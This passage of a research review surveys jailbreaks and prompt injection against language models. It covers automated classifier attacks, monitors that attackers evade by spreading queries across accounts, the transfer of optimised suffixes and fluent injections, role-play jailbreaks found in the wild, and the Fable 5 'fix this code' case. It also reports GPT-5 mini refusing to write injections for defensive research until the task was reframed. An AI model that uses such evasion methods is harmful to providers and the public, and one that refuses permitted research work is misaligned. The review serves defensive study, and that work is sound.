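Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated black-box attack it knew of to succeed against its classifiers, and that the result would have qualified as universal in its prize programme. OpenAI confirmed that no earlier automated attack had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written attack.

The gibberish prefix got the prompt past the classifiers, and a simple human-written jailbreak got the main model to answer. Neither would have been enough alone. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, describes the jailbreak of the main model as much easier to develop than the prefix.

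The prices leave out most of the work. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. The team withheld parts of the method and released no attack strings. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and the result doesn't show that such attackers could do the same.

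It also applies to particular versions. Davies and colleagues attacked Sonnet 4.5's classifiers as they stood on 27 November 2025, four days before Anthropic began a month-long trial of its final successor system on real traffic. Both companies have since added defences against the attack. A perplexity filter might catch prefixes in the published style, but the search only needs to know whether a prompt was blocked, and it could learn that from a filter too.

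### Watching accounts and batches of queries

The search set off the classifiers many times. Davies and colleagues used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they say an ordinary OpenAI account would probably have lost access. They therefore recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one alone.

Repeated blocks are strong evidence of an attack because honest users seldom cause them. Suppose an attacker sends 660,000 queries and the classifiers block half. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the same number of honest queries would produce 330 blocks. The difference would still be clear if the attacker spread the queries over 24,000 accounts. Each account would send about 28 queries and collect about 14 blocks, whereas an honest user sending 28 queries would have about a 1.4% chance of a single block. The difference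 would be smaller for chemists and biologists, whose legitimate questions cause more false alarms.

The number of accounts in this example is realistic. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a campaign that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy a Claude model's abilities by collecting its answers. Khilar tested whether a company could detect such copying from the queries alone. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost nothing. A monitor that compared accounts caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

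The test was easier than real life because hostile accounts made up at least 14% of those in view. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no method that was both sensitive and reliable. Groups of honest users also behave alike, such as when a customer runs the same benchmark from several accounts. Suppose such a group behaves exactly like the attackers in a share π of weeks, and the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. The monitor can then detect the attackers in at most α/π of weeks, which is 5% if α = 1% and π = 20%. A jailbreak search should be easier to find than copying because it produces a series of blocked queries. But safety researchers testing the same classifiers would produce a similar series, so a company would need some way to recognise them.

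Looking at more messages helps only if the individual messages contain some evidence. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps a running total over a conversation:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ).

Here ℓᵢ is positive if message i looks more like part of an attack than part of an innocent conversation. The monitor stops the conversation when G reaches a limit. If four messages score −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, the total ends at 0.4, far below a limit of 2. Splitting an attack into harmless questions keeps the total low. The monitor missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks, even though nobody had designed them to evade it.

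*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a 2026 conference paper written partly in response to Davies and colleagues, tests prompts in batches instead of scoring each message. It compares the main model's internal states on a batch with its states on traffic known to be free of attacks, and a statistical test estimates whether the two sets differ by more than chance. The test detected jailbreaks better than standard tests of the same kind on one public collection.

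All these monitors are most likely to catch an attacker who is still searching for a jailbreak. The prefixes that Davies and colleagues found also worked on new questions, so someone who obtained a finished prefix could use it without repeating the search and might trigger few blocks. McKenzie and colleagues note that the version of STACK developed on another pipeline is less likely to attract attention because it sends the target only the 40 rewritten prompts for each request.

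## Which attacks transfer to other models and other requests

A finished jailbreak saves other attackers the work of finding their own only if it works beyond the model or request it was made for. It may transfer to other models, or it may be universal, meaning that it works across many requests, and it can have one property without the other. For example, Davies and colleagues' random-looking prefixes worked on new questions about biological weapons, but the team ran a separate search for each company's system.

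A single success rate can hide whether an attack works across requests or across models. For example, a suffix that works on 90% of new requests to model A and on none to model B averages 45% over the two models, although it is highly universal on model A and doesn't transfer to model B at all.

Transfer matters most for gradient-based attacks such as GCG, which can reach a closed model only by transferring from another model. An attacker who uses PAIR or TAP can search for jailbreaks by querying the closed model directly, so transfer only reduces the number of queries and the risk of detection.

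### The transfer results of 2023

Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open chat models, then tried them on 388 new requests to commercial chatbots. The test therefore measured transfer to new models and universality across requests together.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
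| Suffix from Vicuna models | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These numbers gave gibberish suffixes their reputation for transferring well. Repeated tries raised the highest numbers, because the last row counts a request as broken if any of the four suffixes worked. For PaLM 2, the team also sampled eight answers and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The attack almost never worked on Claude 2, even with four suffixes to try.

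Some of the failures came from the wording of the request. When a team member spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5, nearly all of them succeeded.

### A wider set of models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested the same method on 13 open models. They had first circulated the study under a blunter title, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). Some models answer many harmful requests without any attack, so they measured only what the suffix added:

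ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it),

where ASR is the attack success rate.

Suffixes from Zou and colleagues' source models raised success rates on a few lightly guarded models. On all six models whose safety training used preference optimisation, which teaches a model from comparisons between better and worse answers, the average gain was close to zero. When Meade and colleagues copied the original set-up, they got similar results on the models that both teams had tested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4. Their study reaches a different conclusion from Zou and colleagues' because it includes more models that are hard to break.

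Optimising suffixes on a well-guarded model didn't help them transfer. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and those made on 13B failed on 7B, even though these are two sizes of the same model. However, many of these suffixes barely worked on the model they were made on. On Llama 2 13B, the average gain was four percentage points after up to 24 hours of optimisation. A suffix that fails on its source model is unlikely to work on others, so this result may reflect a weak optimiser as much as poor transfer.

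Fluent prompts transferred no better. Meade and colleagues also developed prompts on Vicuna with AutoDAN, which evolves readable role-play prompts. These transferred inconsistently and did especially badly on the six preference-trained models, so unreadable text can't have caused those failures.

In the same study, some suffixes worked on many different requests but did not transfer reliably to other models. On four of the models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, suffixes optimised on 25 requests also worked on requests from other collections, including ones about hate speech, which the original 25 did not cover. The test requests were all short and similar in style, so the suffixes might do worse on longer ones.

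*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024) argues nearly the opposite, that optimised suffixes are inherently universal and transferable, even when the attacker optimises on one model and one request. Its attack, IRIS, adds an objective that switches off the model's internal safety feature. IRIS suffixes reached success rates of 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 86% on GPT-4o mini.

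The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Meade and colleagues asked whether an ordinary GCG run reliably produces a suffix that works on most other models, and they explicitly say that transferable suffixes may exist. IRIS is evidence that optimizing for a different objective can find some, at least for the cheaper closed models of 2024.

### Better optimisers and transfer

If weak optimisation alone explained poor transfer, stronger optimisers should fix it. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) strengthens GCG by changing its loss. In the first stage, the loss rewards an agreeable opening and penalises refusals that might follow it. Once the opening appears, the loss instead penalises whatever harmless continuation the model is writing, which pushes the search towards answers with real content. With a separate suffix for each request, the attack succeeded every time on Vicuna 7B,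 Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

Xu and colleagues then optimised one universal suffix on Vicuna 7B and tried it on four closed models.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The new method helped a lot on GPT-3.5 Turbo but hardly at all on other models. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a test set of about 50 requests, so 4% would be two answers. The set also included the 25 requests used to optimise the suffix, so the 82% overstates how well the suffix works on new requests.

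Transfer between small open models can be much higher. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on 20 source models and tried 2,000 of the resulting prompts on five older targets. On the most vulnerable target, Mistral 7B, 36% succeeded. With different requests and only five source models, the rate on Mistral was 11.8%, and the average over all five targets was 5.3%. The transfer rate therefore depends on the requests and source models as well as the target.

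### Gibberish and fluent text against AI agents

Most comparisons of gibberish and fluent attacks used chatbots. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared them on agents that can send email, move money, book travel and post to Slack in a simulated office. The attacks are indirect prompt injections, planted in material the agent reads. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's action. A program checks this by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards, which avoids the usual problem of judging answers.

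Hofer and colleagues combined five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of four settings, giving 80 pairs. GCG placed 15 optimised tokens before the attacker's plain instruction and 15 after it. TAP used an attacker model, GPT-5, to write and revise readable text. Each method had a single-task version, which produced an injection for one known pair, and a universal version, which produced reusable text to wrap around any instruction.

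| Target | GCG, single-task | GCG, universal | TAP, single-task | TAP, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 24.1% | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | under 1% | under 1% | 4.5% | 4.7% |

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the fluent attack (TAP) did almost twice as well as the gibberish one (GCG), although TAP had no access to the weights. A universal GCG run took about 22 hours on one graphics card, and a universal TAP run took 2.4 hours. The gradients may not have helped GCG at all here, because a version that proposed tokens at random did at least as well in two of the four settings.

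The GPT-5 row doesn't test which kind of text GPT-5 resists better, because only TAP searched on GPT-5 itself. The GCG strings came from open models, since nobody outside OpenAI has GPT-5's gradients. A real attacker would face the same limitation.

How widely an injection worked also depended on the target model. Hofer and colleagues developed the universal injections on 18 pairs from three of the settings and held out travel. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's injections worked nearly as well on travel tasks as on familiar ones, while GCG's lost more of their effect. On GPT-5, TAP's injections worked on new combinations within the three familiar settings but never on travel.

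The attacker model made a large difference, especially for universal injections. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5 mini lowered single-task success on Qwen3-4B from 44.6% to 36.6% and universal success from 45.2% to 10.7%. With GPT-5 as the target, universal success fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Universal injections are harder to write than single-task ones because the same text must work with any instruction in any task.

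Safety training also hinders the attacker model. GPT-5 mini sometimes refused to write an injection, or wrote one that openly warned the target not to trust it. At first, about 47% of its results were refusals or empty strings. The team cut this to about 23% by presenting the work as a defensive assessment and giving refusals the lowest score. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5 mini, so comparing them doesn't separate ability to write injections from willingness to write them.

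To test transfer, Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models, using 20 of the pairs.

| Target | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
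| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect on other Qwen models but lost nearly all of it on models outside the Qwen family. Universal strings had lower original success rates than single-task strings but lost less of their effect on other models. On Qwen3-32B, they kept 76% of their original success rate, compared with 40% for single-task strings. This may be because a string that has to work in many situations depends less on the details of any one model.

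The success rates within the Qwen family may overstate the effect of the optimised gibberish, because each string also contains the attacker's instruction in plain English. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone worked about a quarter of the time in the Slack tasks and a fifth of the time in the banking tasks. Without the same baseline for the larger Qwen models, it is unclear how much the gibberish contributed to the attacks on them.

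Hofer and colleagues also write that successful attacks on small models fail almost completely on GPT-5, but they measured this only for GCG. For readable text, they found that different injections worked on Qwen3-4B and GPT-5. Qwen3-4B often obeyed the first injection that claimed to come from an administrator. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and was more likely to follow text that looked like part of the document, such as payment details on a bill. TAP's injections for Qwen3-4B would therefore probably do badly on GPT-5. Both kinds of injection are fluent, but only text that looks like part of the document would seem innocent to someone reading it.

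### Attacks that people wrote

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how fluent attacks transfer between models, using data from a public competition. In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an injection usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and not mention it in its final reply to the user. The team then reran 2,679 successful injections on all 13 models and two more.

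Injections transferred better from resistant models to vulnerable ones than the other way around. The 44 injections that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Injections that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Readable text written by people can therefore fail to transfer from an open model to a closed one, just as gibberish does. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 injections that worked on Qwen but on no closed model.

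Many injections also failed when the team repeated them on the model they originally broke. On the Claude and GPT models, 50% or more worked again. A transfer rate of 44–81% is therefore roughly what we would expect if the injections worked about as well on the new models as on the original one.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that breaking a resistant model requires exploiting a more fundamental weakness. A simpler explanation also fits, in which each injection has a strength and works on every model with a lower threshold. If the most resistant model has a threshold of 7, an injection of strength 8 works on every model, while one of strength 3 works only on the weakest. Even this explanation assumes that injections rank in a similar order of strength against each model, which wouldn't be true if each model had its own unrelated flaws. The competition probably exaggerated the pattern, because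 participants could reuse a successful injection on other models. Some of the 44 may have started out as attacks on weaker models.

One family of readable injections worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. It consisted of 63 nearly identical texts, all from one participant, that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel.

An injection doesn't need to overcome a refusal to explain weapons, so these rates may not carry over to direct jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports a direct jailbreak of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model that refused every harmful request put to it plainly. The jailbreak was a readable prompt that someone had written for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It succeeded unchanged on 100% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear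 weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The attack took about 15 minutes.

That result combines transfer with universality, and it matters in practice because nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But both models come from one developer and probably share training data and methods. Struppek and colleagues don't report whether the same text works on another company's model.

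Cost estimates give indirect evidence that jailbreaks don't transfer freely between companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the DeepSeek test, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. It reports that the costs differ by more than a hundredfold, with no universal jailbreak found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. If jailbreaks transferred freely, an attacker could develop one on the least secure model and use it on the others, so the costs would be much closer together.

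### Why some attacks transfer

Mismatched tokenizers may explain some of the cases where gibberish fails to transfer, but a shared tokenizer is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different model families use different ones. GCG chooses a sequence of tokens, but the attacker sends text, which the target may split in other places. Ordinary words are more likely to be split the same way than fragments of code and punctuation are. However, Zou and colleagues found transfer to models that split the same text quite differently, while Meade and colleagues found none between two sizes of Llama 2, which share a tokenizer.

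Overfitting has better support. An optimiser can exploit peculiarities of its source model that no other model has. Zou and colleagues saw transfer rise during the first half of a 500-step run and then decline, even though the loss on the source models was still falling slowly. Meade and colleagues ran their optimisation for about 1,730 steps on average, which may have hurt transfer in their main tests. Long runs can't be the whole explanation, because they also found no transfer to Llama 2 7B when they stopped at 500 steps. Overfitting is also consistent with universal strings surviving better in the agent study, since optimising a string on many tasks leaves fewer task-specific details to exploit.

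Shared training data could explain why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it is partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Researchers have long known from image classifiers that attacks transfer well between a model and its copy. TAO-Attack's success rates of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8% on GPT-4 Turbo fit that explanation. But GPT-3.5 was also easier to break, and either fact alone could produce the gap. As a cleaner test, Zou and colleagues proposed training similar copies of other closed models to see whether attacks on those models improve.

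A model trained on another model's answers can learn to refuse the same requests without becoming as resistant to attack. Meade and colleagues trained a model on Llama 2's answers, and it learned to refuse plain requests almost as reliably as Llama 2 does, but it was much easier to break with GCG.

Wertheizer and colleagues attribute transfer to shared internal representations. They gave pairs of models the same harmful prompts and measured how similarly the two models represented them internally. Within a model family, attacks transferred much more between more similar pairs, with a rank correlation of +0.91. Across families, the correlation was −0.34, so attacks transferred somewhat less between more similar pairs. Three other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Models in the same family also tend to share data, tokenizers and training methods, any of which could produce the correlation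 within families. The explanation fails across families, which is the case that matters more for an attacker who wants to reach a closed model.

The team got stronger evidence by training small add-ons that made a model's internal states on harmful prompts less like those of a reference model. Transfer to all five targets fell to 1.1% or less. On Mistral 7B, the success rate of suffixes reused on new requests also fell from 51% to 1.8%, so transfer and universality may partly share a cause. However, the training also pushed the model's states towards refusal. Reducing the similarity alone still stopped nearly all attacks, but at full strength it made answers to harmless requests worse, so it may have disrupted far more than the structure that attacks exploit.

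The defence also had little effect on TAP, a fluent attack. When TAP searched directly on the defended Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 42% of requests, compared with 50% on the undefended model, so it mostly didn't depend on whatever the defence removed.

The strength of the target's own defences predicts transfer across companies more simply than any of these explanations. Models that resist attacks developed on them also tend to resist attacks developed elsewhere, whether the text is a GCG suffix, an AutoDAN role-play or an injection written by a person. The gradient studies did not test one important case, a suffix optimised on an open model near the frontier. Hofer and colleagues used a source model with four billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues used one with seven billion. Hofer and colleagues say it is an open question whether the transfer gap will persist as open models catch up.

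## Which attacks are used outside the laboratory

Most jailbreaks that ordinary users write are readable, and many rely on role-play. Professional testers also use ciphers, and some attackers avoid the need for a jailbreak. The evidence comes from prompts shared online, logs of chatbot conversations, bounty programmes and companies' investigations of misuse, each of which leaves out some attackers.

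### Prompts that people share

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, which averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt.

The team grouped jailbreaks with similar wording, and the 11 largest groups all relied on readable instructions. Some cast ChatGPT as a character without rules or pretended that a "developer mode" was switched on. Others claimed that the conversation was exempt from the usual ethics, or set the request in a fictional world. Most were close in meaning to harmless prompts that set up a role-playing game.

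Most of the people sharing jailbreak prompts seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once, though 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days. They could also get around a patch without much skill. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

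A collection like this contains only what people chose to share. Some Discord users asked others to keep prompts off public sites so that companies wouldn't notice them, and one family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. People also have little reason to post a suffix that works on only one request, whereas anyone can reuse a role-play prompt with a blank for the request. GCG also appeared only in July 2023, more than halfway through the period.

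### What users type into chatbots

Chat logs include jailbreaks from people who never post their prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to label the tactics in 16,854 jailbreaks from two public collections of conversations, whose users had not been told to attack anything. The labelling identified about 5,700 distinct tactics, such as putting a disclaimer before the harmful content or disguising it as a joke. The average prompt combined more than six tactics, compared with fewer than five for prompts written by PAIR or TAP.

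The selection procedure probably removed most unreadable jailbreaks. The researchers kept only single-message conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the answer. They then kept a prompt only if it got a harmful answer from Tulu 2 7B, a small model with light safety training. A model of that size would struggle to decode a cipher, and a suffix optimised on another model might well fail on it. Keeping only single-message conversations also excluded attackers who split a task across several messages.

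Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, started from 2.2 million conversations, including some from contests at the DEF CON hacker conference. They measured whether jailbreaks were more complex than ordinary chat, using Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y),

where X is the score of a randomly chosen jailbreak and Y the score of a randomly chosen normal conversation. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and the team treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

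The average difference (δ) over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest was in length, where δ was 0.20, so a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal conversation about 60% of the time. A small language model measured a negligible difference in how predictable the wording was, so a perplexity filter would have done little against these users.

Creo and colleagues conclude that human jailbreaks have a natural limit to their complexity, but they counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the model's text as toxic. An exchange of insults could qualify, while a polite and successful request for instructions to make a nerve agent might not. Their statistic, δ, also can't rule out rare attacks, because it could change by at most 0.02 if 1% of the jailbreaks were gibberish.

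The most common attack technique isn't necessarily the most successful. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a challenge in which participants attacked a model on nine tasks. Among attacks that used a single technique, 51 presented the request in a harmless context, and under a quarter of these succeeded. Another 41 relied on tricks with words and 36 built up gradually. Twelve of each succeeded, or about 30%.

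### Bounty hunters and professional testers

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks they report look very different from the shared prompts. The 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* came from Anthropic's bounty programme, experts at the UK and US government institutes, and published research. Most are ciphers, and the rest use techniques such as role-play, prompt injection and optimised suffixes. Some of the 28 combine several methods.

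The researchers picked the 28 for variety, so we can't estimate from them what share of bounty submissions use ciphers. They do show that skilled people attacking guarded models often choose unreadable text, and design it by hand rather than finding it with an optimiser. A bounty also affects what people look for. Anthropic's programme rewards universal jailbreaks, which a criminal who wants a single answer doesn't need.

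### Misuse that companies detect

AI companies can see attacks that no volunteer would report. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, describes a Chinese-backed group that used Claude agents to carry out 80–90% of each operation, with people intervening at only four to six points per intrusion.

Those figures show how the group divided the work but little about how it worded its prompts. Many steps in an intrusion, such as scanning a network or testing passwords, are also steps in an authorised security test. An attacker can therefore ask for them in the same professional language a tester would use, without a strange-looking prompt.

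A company's records cover only its own models and the misuse it notices. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's threat reports, points out that sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. The records therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to a leading AI model because of a reported jailbreak. According to two accounts, the prompt was an ordinary request to fix some code.

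Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises media reports that Amazon researchers then used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June.

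Calls between the government and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went badly. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior official told Politico that the export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

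Anthropic's side disputed much of this. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously heard about a national security threat. The company also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An administration official replied that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

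Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the evening of 12 June imposed a licence requirement covering every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer whose script was querying Fable 5 every minute, saw it stop answering at 9:59 pm Washington time.

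The White House may have had another motive for the export limits. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials hadn't mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as a narrow jailbreak that "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix its flaws. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, an expert on disclosing software flaws, who says Anthropic didn't pay her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new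 code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied with "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter calling for the controls to end, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too.

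The two sides were partly considering different things. Officials worried about what the model could do once someone got past its safeguards, while Anthropic assessed what Amazon's researchers had obtained. The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these outputs gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what the same request would produce on code with a serious, undiscovered flaw, because Amazon's researchers worked with flaws that were already known or that they had planted.

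Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and agencies. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 went back online the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new safeguard classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

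### Requests with an innocent reading

"Fix this code" is natural in every sense because the wording is common, anyone can read it, and a reviewer would take it for an innocent request, which it nearly always is. Unlike with a conspicuous role-play prompt, an attacker and an honest programmer may send exactly the same words.

A classifier can use a prompt's wording only if attackers and honest users word things differently. By Bayes' rule,

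odds of an attacker after reading = odds before reading × P(prompt | attacker) / P(prompt | honest user).

If attackers and honest users are equally likely to send a prompt, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prompt gives no evidence about which group the sender belongs to. If one in 10,000 senders is an attacker, a classifier that blocks the prompt refuses 9,999 honest users for each attacker it stops.

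A script that tests a repair often tries to trigger the flaw, so the same script can show an attacker how to exploit an unrepaired system. Moussouris therefore argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block it, but the model then refused more harmless coding requests, which supports her point about the trade-off.

Whether such a request is a jailbreak is also debatable, because it depends on what the safeguards should refuse. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list in which it classed fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign and said that Fable 5 should not generate exploits automatically. The Amazon case involved both kinds of work. Anthropic also wrote that many security skills can be used legitimately or harmfully, depending on who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It expects to block such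 uses until it can restrict them to people it knows to be trustworthy.

Along with the list, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. A plain-English request that anyone might think of would score high for ease of discovery, while a gibberish prefix that took specialists months to find would score zero. But a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating without further scoring. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, "fix this code" would get that rating. Anthropic drew up the scale just after the dispute, so it has an obvious interest in the result.

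### Ways to avoid jailbreaking

An attacker who can download a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak prompt. Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, that safeguards had improved much less for such models because attackers can remove the safeguards.

An open model can replace a jailbroken closed one only if it is capable enough for the attacker's task. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, but weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. The two closed models had come out only about one to two months earlier. Attackers who want routine help can therefore use an open model, but those who need the best available skills still have a reason to jailbreak a closed one.

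Criminals appear to be taking the easier route. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had predicted that most groups other than highly capable states would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. In November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combined ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software came from legitimate security testing, and the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

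Illegal resellers sell access to a company's models without its permission. The model's own safeguards still apply, so a buyer may need a jailbreak for some requests. But the account isn't in the buyer's name, and if the company bans it, the reseller can open another. If a reseller mixes many customers' prompts on one account, the company will also find it harder to recognise one person's repeated attempts. Resold access thus weakens the monitoring that would catch a long search for a gibberish prefix.

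### What the absence of gibberish shows

None of the large groups of shared jailbreaks consists of optimised strings, but this doesn't show that gibberish attacks are only a laboratory concern. If 1,405 jailbreaks drawn at random from all those in use included no gibberish, the true share would probably be below about 0.2%, since a larger share would produce at least one example more than 95% of the time. The actual collections are far from random, however, and a small share of attacks can cause much of the harm.

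Uneven detection can further distort the apparent share of gibberish attacks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks use gibberish and the other 950 are fluent. If a company detects 10% of the gibberish attacks and 50% of the fluent ones, it sees 5 and 475, so gibberish appears to make up about 1% of attacks when the real figure is 5%. A company could also overestimate the share, because a perplexity filter easily catches plain GCG strings.

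Even a complete record would show only which attacks people preferred under the defences of the time. If an attacker can try repeatedly, and each try has the same cost and the same independent chance of success, the expected cost of a successful attack is the cost of one try divided by that chance. The table gives an invented example in which a new defence stops most role-play attacks but has no effect on gibberish ones.

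| Method | Cost per try | Success before → after | Expected cost before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | $1 | 20% → 0.1% | $5 → $1,000 |
| Gibberish search | $300 | 50% → 50% | $600 → $600 |

Before the change, a sensible attacker would never use gibberish, and the records would contain none. Afterwards, gibberish would be the cheaper jailbreak, though no more effective. If an open model can do the job for $50, the attacker will use neither method, and the company will see no attack.

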